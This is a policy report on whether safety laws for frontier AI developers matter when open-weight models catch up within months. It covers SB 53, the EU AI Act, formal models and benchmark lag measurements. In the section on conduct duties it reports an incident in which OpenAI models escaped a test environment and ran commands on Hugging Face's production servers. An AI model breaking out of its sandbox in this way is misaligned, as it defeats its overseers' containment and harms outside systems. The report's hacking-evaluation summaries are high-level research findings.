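# Do safety laws for frontier AI developers matter if open-weight models follow within months?

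## What the dispute is about

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union wrote such duties into its AI Act in 2024. California followed in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. According to *United States*, an overview of the American requirements by the lawyer Tam, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028.

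Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these trail the leading models by months. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK government's AI Security Institute recently put the delay at four to seven months on tests of hacking skill. Critics conclude that rules for the leading developers cannot achieve much. Defenders answer that the rules were never meant to stop the followers, and that what the rules produce will last after the followers catch up.

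### Open and closed weights

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a licensed host, and customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it. The hardware needed can be substantial. Kimi K3, for example, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

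With a closed model, every request passes through the company's systems. According to Kristian Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the company can see how customers open accounts and pay, whether they hide behind proxies, and what patterns their queries form. It can refuse a request, close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Because Anthropic controlled access to its Mythos and Fable models, it was able to cut off access after the US government issued an order against them in June 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an export-control directive that cut off people who were not US citizens, while CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that both models went offline worldwide.

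Developers cannot shut off access to weights they have published. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but CEPS notes that people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers who release weights lose the ability to revoke access, update guardrails or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own customers, but not people who run copies elsewhere. Even if a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, anyone can download the weights and retrain it to comply, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

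Supporters of open weights see it as an advantage that no company or government can take the model away and that researchers can study and modify it freely. The Hindustan Times article *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* concedes that nobody can recall released weights, but still favours them because they free countries from dependence on a single foreign supplier.

### What the laws ask

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill, these large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law leaves the framework's content largely to the company.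 Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report certain serious incidents to the state. The EU's rules on systemic risk, roughly the large-scale risks that the most capable models bring, start at a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. CSIS lists four duties under those rules: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. Neither list of duties includes getting a permit before release.

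Neither statute groups its duties by how they reduce risk. The grouping below is this report's own and is meant to show which duties a short lead can defeat.

An access-limiting duty restricts who can use a model's dangerous capabilities, or how. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed one by requiring developers to build in the ability to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, and CSIS did not find the shutdown provision in any of the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. An information duty requires the developer to publish or report what it knows. SB 53, for example, gives a company 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. A conduct duty governs how the developer tests, secures and uses its own models, whether or not others have similar ones. The EU's cybersecurity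 requirement is one example.

Accidents show the value of a conduct duty most clearly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and run commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Stout cites the episode as proof that leading laboratories struggle to contain their own systems. Weights published by other developers played no part in the failure, and it would have been just as serious if an open-weight rival had been only a week behind.

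One requirement can belong to more than one kind. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, which provides information, and to follow it, which governs conduct. If the developer commits in the framework to blocking requests about pathogens, following it also limits access. But the developer chose that commitment and can change it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore limits access mainly through commitments that developers write for themselves.

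### The claim that the rules are futile

The critics argue that whether a criminal can use a model to break into a power company depends on what the model can do, not on whether a better one exists. After one developer reaches that level of capability, others reach it later and at lower cost. Safeguards at the leading firms protect the power company only until one of these developers publishes its model's weights, from a country the law does not reach or with a model below the law's threshold.

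Helen Toner makes this argument most clearly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes policies with frontier targets, which cover whatever systems are most advanced at the time, from policies with fixed-capability targets, which cover a set level of ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Building the most advanced systems stays expensive, so governments can find the few firms doing it, but reaching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. She compares this falling cost to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

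Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were costly but partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the core techniques are public and rivals can match a new capability within months. They argue that if restricting access delays rivals by a few months at most, a government that insists on it will have to keep adding restrictions, first licences for new models and then limits on open weights and on what researchers may publish. They would rather put the effort into resilience, which means helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security holes, or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

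A related objection is that the laws miss smaller models that may be dangerous. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls the usual approach the "Big Compute" paradigm, which assumes that danger comes from closed models trained on large clusters that governments can track. It argues that small, open and decentralised models undermine this assumption. An industry coalition made a similar argument about SB 1047 in a letter published by the software trade body SIIA (2024), saying that smaller models can carry greater risks than larger ones. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he warned of "a false sense of security" for the same reason. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Singer and Phillips-Robins, who favour the law, acknowledged in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that DeepSeek's latest models at the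 time fell outside it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

This is a strong argument against relying on access limits for long, but a much weaker one against SB 53, and its best advocates do not use it against that law. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency requirements and auditing among the things both camps agree on, and they accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. Toner supports modest delays for the same reason. To conclude from their argument that disclosure laws are futile, a critic must also assume that nobody will make good use of what the leading developers disclose before the followers catch up. That may well be true, but it depends on how governments and companies act, so the followers' speed alone does not establish it.

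### The claim that the rules do harm

Whether safety laws do harm is a separate question from whether they work, and it needs its own evidence. The best-known advocate of the claim that they do harm is David Sacks, an investor and White House technology adviser. After Kimi K3 matched or beat American models on several benchmarks, he wrote "This is how you lose the AI race", and warned that other countries would not follow American rules. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) shows that he was referring to bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, neither of which is part of SB 53.

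Industry groups have made this charge against California's bills. A coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, said that SB 1047 would "only hamstring businesses" building technology to protect against "dangerous models developed elsewhere". BSA, which represents software companies, warned that SB 53 could hamper developers' ability to train models, and CTA (2025), the Consumer Technology Association, pointed to "competitive risks" from the timing and scope of its transparency reports. Both groups were objecting to a stricter version of SB 53 than the one Newsom signed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that by September 2025 legislators had dropped mandatory audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors,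 said the bill applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training.

Sacks also suspects regulatory capture, in which large firms welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors more than themselves. That suspicion fits restrictions on open-weight models better than SB 53, whose main burdens fall only on large firms.

### The claim that the rules leave something lasting

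Defenders of these laws can accept almost everything critics say about the spread of capabilities. They argue that placing a duty on the leading developers has three benefits that remain after a follower publishes its weights: knowledge about what is coming, norms that later developers may adopt, and safeguards already tested at scale.

The newest full statement of the case for transparency laws is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. On this view, SB 53 exists largely to produce evidence for better policy later. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies check them. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, had adopted the same "trust,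 but verify" approach in July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Support extends to the free-market American Enterprise Institute, where John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that outpaces detailed rules.

Toner is sceptical about long-term restriction, but her essay gives the best reason to want that evidence quickly. She calls the gap between the frontier and widely available models an adaptation buffer, a period in which governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. To prepare, governments need to know what the newest models can do, and the companies that built them usually find out first. On this reasoning, a shorter lead makes early disclosure more urgent, unless the lead is too short for anyone to act. Alexander also expects that a lead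 of about six months for closed models would give time for warning and preparation.

The claim about norms has some support, since Ziosi and her co-writers credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. It is less clear whether such norms reach the developers of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. CEPS describes one possible future in which reputation and access to the European market drive convergence on responsible release, and another in which capabilities spread faster than regulators can respond.

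The defence also has a weakness, because it depends on somebody using the time. CEPS observes that early access to Mythos went first to firms like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking to be included. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, but doubt that the American government is currently good at it. If they are right, even accurate and prompt disclosures could change little.

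### What evidence could settle it

The two sides make claims about different things, so no single kind of evidence can decide between them. Theory can show which duties should lose their value as followers catch up, and on what assumptions. Measurements of the lag show how much time there is before followers catch up, and the legal texts show which followers the duties already cover. Company disclosures and incident reports can reveal whether governments learned something new, but seldom what they would have done without it. Experiments that alter model weights test which safeguards still work after the weights are published. Surveys of developers' practices help show whether followers copy the leaders, and market data help show whether users leave regulated models for unregulated ones. Only history offers completed cases of governments regulating the leading producers of a technology that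 then spread, but none of those technologies could be copied as easily as a file of weights.

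## What theory predicts when followers catch up

The critics' argument depends on each capability getting cheaper to develop after someone first reaches it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of what happens if it does. The model supports the critics' view of how capabilities spread, but it also gives a reason to place duties on the leading developers.

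### Why leaders meet new dangers first

Training an AI model turns money into computation, and computation into performance, meaning something directly measurable such as an error rate. Suppose a developer spends i dollars. The hardware on the market determines how many operations that buys, H(i), and the training methods of the day determine how well a model trained with those operations performs:

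p = A(H(i))

Both H and A improve over time. AI chips delivered about twice as many operations per dollar every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, researchers halved the operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these trends cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

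Better methods lower the price of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same methods also raise the performance that a fixed budget can achieve, which they call the performance effect. A method that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model therefore usually lets the biggest spender build an even better one.

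They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot afford. If X is dangerous, the largest developers cannot keep it to themselves, but because they reach it first, they are in a position to warn others about it.

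The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But when a large developer publishes its weights, everyone else gets the capability immediately, without paying to train it. The lead also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them since then has barely improved their accuracy.

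The first developer to build a dangerous model may not be the first to notice the danger. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call this the unexpected capabilities problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Users have repeatedly found ways to get more out of a model after its release, for example by asking it to reason step by step. If somebody finds such a trick after an equally capable open-weight model is public, the leader's head start gives no early warning of that capability. The case for early warning therefore assumes that developers test thoroughly before release, which a law can require.

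### What a lead of a few months is good for

Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences against a dangerous capability depend on the length of a critical period between its discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. They conclude that governments may need to require leading developers to share information about their advanced models, either publicly or with selected agencies. In their closing discussion, they count the critical period from the day a developer discloses the capability. By that count, if a developer with a four-month lead waits two months to disclose, everyone else has only half as long to prepare.

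They do not think information is always enough. A government can use a better model to find security holes before criminals with a weaker model exploit them. Biology may be different, since even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. They want governments to be ready to restrict the spread of the capability itself where attackers have this kind of advantage.

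Followers' ability to catch up was originally an argument for regulating the leaders. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed this "proliferation problem" as one of three reasons why frontier AI needed its own rules. The best models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. A capability could spread because a developer published the weights, a rival reproduced the result, or somebody stole the model. Within a week of Meta giving researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, users had posted them on several websites. About three months after ChatGPT's launch, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate it, using outputs from another OpenAI model. Reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about two years. They warn that these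 cases are not necessarily typical, and newer measurements better reflect the current lag.

They concluded that governments have to act early, because only the developer has the model before release, and no regulator can impose duties on criminals or hostile states once they have a dangerous capability. They proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and possibly licences. The futility argument also overlooks how conduct duties can guard against theft. Thieves can take a model before its release, so a duty to secure the weights helps preserve whatever lead there is.

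Acting early helps only if someone uses the time gained. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that limiting the spread of capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. In addition to such limits, they recommended adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

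Toner's adaptation buffer applies much the same idea to the gap between leaders and followers. In her account, the buffer can begin before the leaders reach a capability, once there is a clear forecast that they will. Governments can therefore lengthen it at either end, by delaying wide release or by finding out sooner what is coming. For example, OpenAI wrote in a 2025 safety report that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun. A duty to report such results early gives defenders more time without restricting anyone's access.

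Toner also lists what they might do with it: train the operators of power and water systems, build new defensive tools into widely used software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Some steps, such as warning software companies, are quick, but much of the work would take far longer than four months. She concedes that the buffer may be too short or the adaptations too hard. She limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

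### Which duties the argument counts against

Limiting access to a model loses most of its value once an equivalent open-weight model appears, but information about what the model can do can remain useful after that. A utility that learned in January how a new model breaks into its control systems can still use that knowledge in June, when attackers have a free model that does the same. The information would be worthless only if nobody could act on it, or if everyone could learn the same thing just as early from the open-weight release.

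Narayanan and Kapoor also object that access limits can weaken society's defences even while they work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that if only a few firms may offer powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and a flaw in that model becomes a flaw in every product built on it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on restricting access to a capability will also be poorly prepared if the weights leak. Their objection extends to measures inside the model, such as training it to forget dangerous knowledge or restricting how customers can retrain it. Companies' own safety frameworks include some commitments of this type.

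Like their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this one supports transparency requirements. It lists them, with incident reporting and whistleblower protection, among the policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. These policies closely resemble the information duties in SB 53. But the two writers are more doubtful here than in the later essay that anyone can establish an AI system's risks before people use it. If they are right, the risk assessments that developers publish with a new model will be less useful than the incident reports they file afterwards.

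Followers catching up affects conduct duties the least, as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment illustrates. These duties are connected to the length of the lead only indirectly. Pilz and colleagues note that the gap might narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities, so a burdensome conduct duty could shorten the lead that access limits depend on. That is a reason to weigh the duty's burden, but it does not make the duty pointless.

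### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with made-up numbers shows how the length of the lag affects the comparison. "Harm" here means any outcome one wants to reduce.

Suppose a new capability causes 10 units of harm a month if unchecked, and an open-weight model with the same capability appears after four months. Suppose also that a law requires the leading developer to limit access, which prevents 80% of the harm until the open-weight model appears and none afterwards. The law then prevents 8 units of harm a month for four months, or 32 units in total.

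Now suppose that an information duty does nothing at first, but that what defenders learn from it cuts harm by 20%, or 2 units a month, from the day the open-weight model appears. After 16 months, which is 20 months after the leader's original release, the duty has also avoided 32 units, and from then on it is ahead.

More generally, the information will have prevented as much harm as the access limit after a number of months equal to the lag times the share of harm the limit stops, divided by the share the information prevents. The amount of harm per month cancels out.

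| Lag | Harm avoided by the access limit | Months to match it if information cuts harm by 5% | by 10% | by 20% | by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 units | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 32 units | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 months | 96 units | 192 | 96 | 48 | 24 |

Which duty prevents more harm depends on how long the capability stays dangerous. Suppose it stays dangerous for two years after the open-weight release, until ordinary security updates have dealt with it. With a lag of four months, the information duty does better than the access limit if it cuts harm by more than about 13%. That threshold falls to a little over 3% with a lag of one month and rises to 40% with a lag of a year, when the access limit would probably be better. If defenders need eight months after the open-weight release before their 20% cut in harm takes effect, it applies for only 16 of the 24 months,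 and with a four-month lag the two duties prevent the same amount of harm.

So the critics are right that a shorter lag weakens the case for access limits. It also strengthens the case for information relative to access limits, but it does not make the information more useful in absolute terms. The information still avoids 2 units a month, or none if defenders ignore it.

That 20% is the least certain number in the example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested", so nobody has a good estimate to replace it. The figure would also vary between societies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the resilience of the receiving society as part of the risk threshold, so the same open-weight release can be acceptable in one society but not in another. It also notes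 that publishing weights can help defenders build their own tools without depending on a central provider.

The example so far covers one capability, but the leaders keep finding new ones, and their lead restarts each time. Suppose they reach a new dangerous capability every six months, and each adds 10 units of harm a month. After three years there would be six, and total harm without any duties would be 1,260 units. The access limit would have avoided 32 units for each capability, or 192 in total. Information that cuts harm by 20% after each open-weight release would have avoided 204 units, but would have caught up with the access limit only after 35 months. A four-month access limit therefore avoids more harm than a single four-month lag suggests, because it applies again to each new capability. But by the end of the three years, all six capabilities are available in open-weight models,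 so the access limit no longer reduces any of the 60 units of harm a month.

For each capability, then, the access limit delays misuse but does not prevent it. Even the figure of 32 units of avoided harm may be too high, because it assumes that the danger ends on a date that does not depend on when it began. If hospitals replace vulnerable software on a fixed schedule, a four-month delay gives criminals four fewer months to attack them. If hospitals act only after the first attacks, the same attacks happen four months later and the delay has prevented no harm. Early information could prompt hospitals to act before the first attacks, so the two duties are worth more together than the comparison implies.

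### Models in which the rules cover only some developers

The arithmetic assumes that the laws don't affect the lag. Critics who say the laws do harm believe the laws help unregulated rivals catch up, and a few formal models are relevant to this claim.

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) comes closest to the situation in dispute. In its setup, an established company and a newcomer each have a stock of training examples. Each chooses what share to label with the best-performing answer and what share with the safest, then fits a model to the result. The established company faces a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely. It therefore has to give more weight to safe answers, which lowers its model's performance.

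The newcomer can then overtake the established company with a limited amount of data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount. When both have limited data, the amount the newcomer needs grows more slowly than the established company's stock once that stock is large. With values chosen to resemble language models, each tenfold increase in the established company's data at first multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by ten, then by about 5.6, and eventually doesn't increase it. In the version where the newcomer also faces a standard and the established company has unlimited data, halving the difference between the two standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by roughly eight, or by about fifteen when the standards are closer together.

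This gives the claim of harm a mechanism, but it applies to some duties more than others. The effect comes from a standard for what the AI model may output. A duty to make the model refuse certain requests could change its training data, but a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident would not. The established company would also face some of this pressure without any law, because the theory treats reputational damage the same way as regulation. The result also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the AI models are linear regressions, which are much simpler than language models, and that safety and performance partly conflict. The more closely safety and performance align, the more data the newcomer needs. Jagadeesan and colleagues do not analyse whether users end up better or worse off, and market data would be needed to show whether customers actually move to less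 regulated models.

People also disagree about how much safety rules slow a developer down in practice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the belief that oversight slows developers so much that a country must give it up to stay competitive. A model that assumes a trade-off between safety and performance cannot settle this disagreement.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) has a more alarming title but is less relevant to the dispute. It studies a supply chain in which one firm builds a general-purpose model, a second firm adapts it to a particular use, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, only safety brings in revenue, and each firm's costs rise with the square of its contribution to safety. If all the cost and revenue coefficients are one and the firms split the revenue equally, they reach a safety level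 of 0.5 without any law, with each contributing 0.25.

Now suppose a law requires only the second firm to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. By the paper's formulas, the builder of the general-purpose model does best by contributing nothing to safety, because the second firm must make up the difference. The final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will backfire in this way however the firms share the revenue, as long as each gets some.

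SB 53 regulates the general-purpose developer, at the other end of the chain. In the paper's numerical example with three specialised firms, regulating only that developer raised safety slightly in all three markets. Suitable standards for both firms did better. With the numbers above, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the finished product doubles safety and raises each firm's profit by a third, because neither firm can cut its contribution after the other has committed. The model assumes penalties strict enough that nobody ignores the law. It also includes only one general-purpose developer, so the specialised firm cannot switch to an unregulated open-weight model, as critics of SB 53 expect it to.

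Disclosure might help followers directly if it taught them how to build better models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines a law that forces a leading developer to make its model more open. Under full openness, the developer cannot keep its business customer in the second period, and in some cases it responds by charging more in the first, which can leave society worse off overall. SB 53 requires developers to disclose information about risks, not to open their models in this way, but a technically detailed report could have a little of the same effect. Confidential reporting to a government agency seems an obvious remedy, but the paper does not establish that it would prevent the loss.

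Formal modeling also gives some support to the defenders' claim about norms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) simulates a race in which developers choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development is less common, and regulation less necessary, when a few developers have many connections to others than when all have about the same number. The first case resembles an industry in which a few prominent companies deal with everyone else. The result makes it more plausible that safe practices can become common without a law that binds every developer, although the simulation does not include a law that binds only the leaders.

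## How soon open models follow, and with how much compute

The worked example above assumed that an open-weight model catches up after four months. That is the best-known estimate of the average lag in 2026, but several other estimates are higher. On tests of hacking skill, the lag is mostly four to seven months, though the strongest open-weight model of July 2026 had not caught up on the hardest tasks. The training compute of these open-weight models is harder to establish, but the available estimates for most of them are just below the EU's threshold and far below California's.

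### The average lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the four-month figure in May 2026. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that open model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

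"Not clearly better" is a generous test, because an open-weight model that is probably worse can still pass. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but both scores have margins of error several points wide. When the researchers required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

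The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. It averaged 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI says the four-month figure may also understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because the leading companies do not always release their best models.

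Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a different method in September 2026 and estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. By Mozilla's estimate, closed models handle tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch's. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models, most of them open-weight, six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests.

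These figures describe models running on large servers. Tom's Hardware notes that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists at least 64 accelerator chips in its setup for running the model. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone running a model privately on modest equipment is therefore more than four months behind, although renting servers removes much of that difference.

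### One model on six tests

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend as much on the test as on the model. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and different groups have found it comparable to closed models released two to seven months earlier.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the model lower. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking and reported separate results for short tasks and long attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Another comparison, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), used the general index of the benchmarking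 firm Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it resembled | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, by CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
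| Long simulated attacks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's short tasks are 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The long attack has 32 steps in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on this attack until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

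Each of the six lags is the time between two release dates. After an open-weight release, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so the average lag over time is longer than the lag at release. These comparisons leave out that waiting time, which Epoch's daily method includes.

### Why followers can look closer than they are

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lags American models depend on who chose the benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In May 2026, CAISI, which had chosen its own benchmarks in advance, put it about eight months behind.

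On three public sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a test of abstract reasoning with mostly private questions, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The mathematics results may make V4 Pro look closer to Opus 4.6 than it is, either because DeepSeek tuned it to well-known tests or because the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate strong models, since both scored above 90%.

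CAISI uses a method from educational testing to combine its results into one ability score for each model. The probability that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

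A comparison on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, similarly found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies and a poor setup can lower the score. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on servers it controlled and reproducing some of Z.ai's published results. The model still scored far below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

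### Longer lags on dangerous tasks

Safety laws target particular dangerous abilities, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a large gap in one of them. Kimi K3 is the clearest case. On 17 July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of its hacking ability. In one part, models were asked to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models built the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

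Kimi K3 did better on the simulated company network, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-run company. The two institutes called their results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

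Later evidence from Epoch AI also suggests that open models lag further behind on hacking than on average. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In the previous section's example, a seven-month lag raises the harm an access limit avoids from 32 units to 56. An information duty would then have to cut harm by about 23%, instead of 13%, to do better over two years.

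Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a different result from a November 2026 experiment, in which an Israeli security firm planted flaws in newly built web applications that the models could not have memorised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating all five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But the test included no Anthropic model, and it measured how well each model worked inside the firm's own product. Finding planted flaws in web applications is also a different skill from building a complete attack on a modern browser.

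An open model may be capable enough to do damage even if it is well behind the closed ones. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. However large the closed models' lead is, it no longer gives browser makers time to prepare for that attack.

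### Whether the lag is growing

The measurements disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months on hacking, compared with 4 to 7 months for 2026. Epoch AI found that the overall lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026. Mozilla estimated that the task length models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would close if those rates continued.

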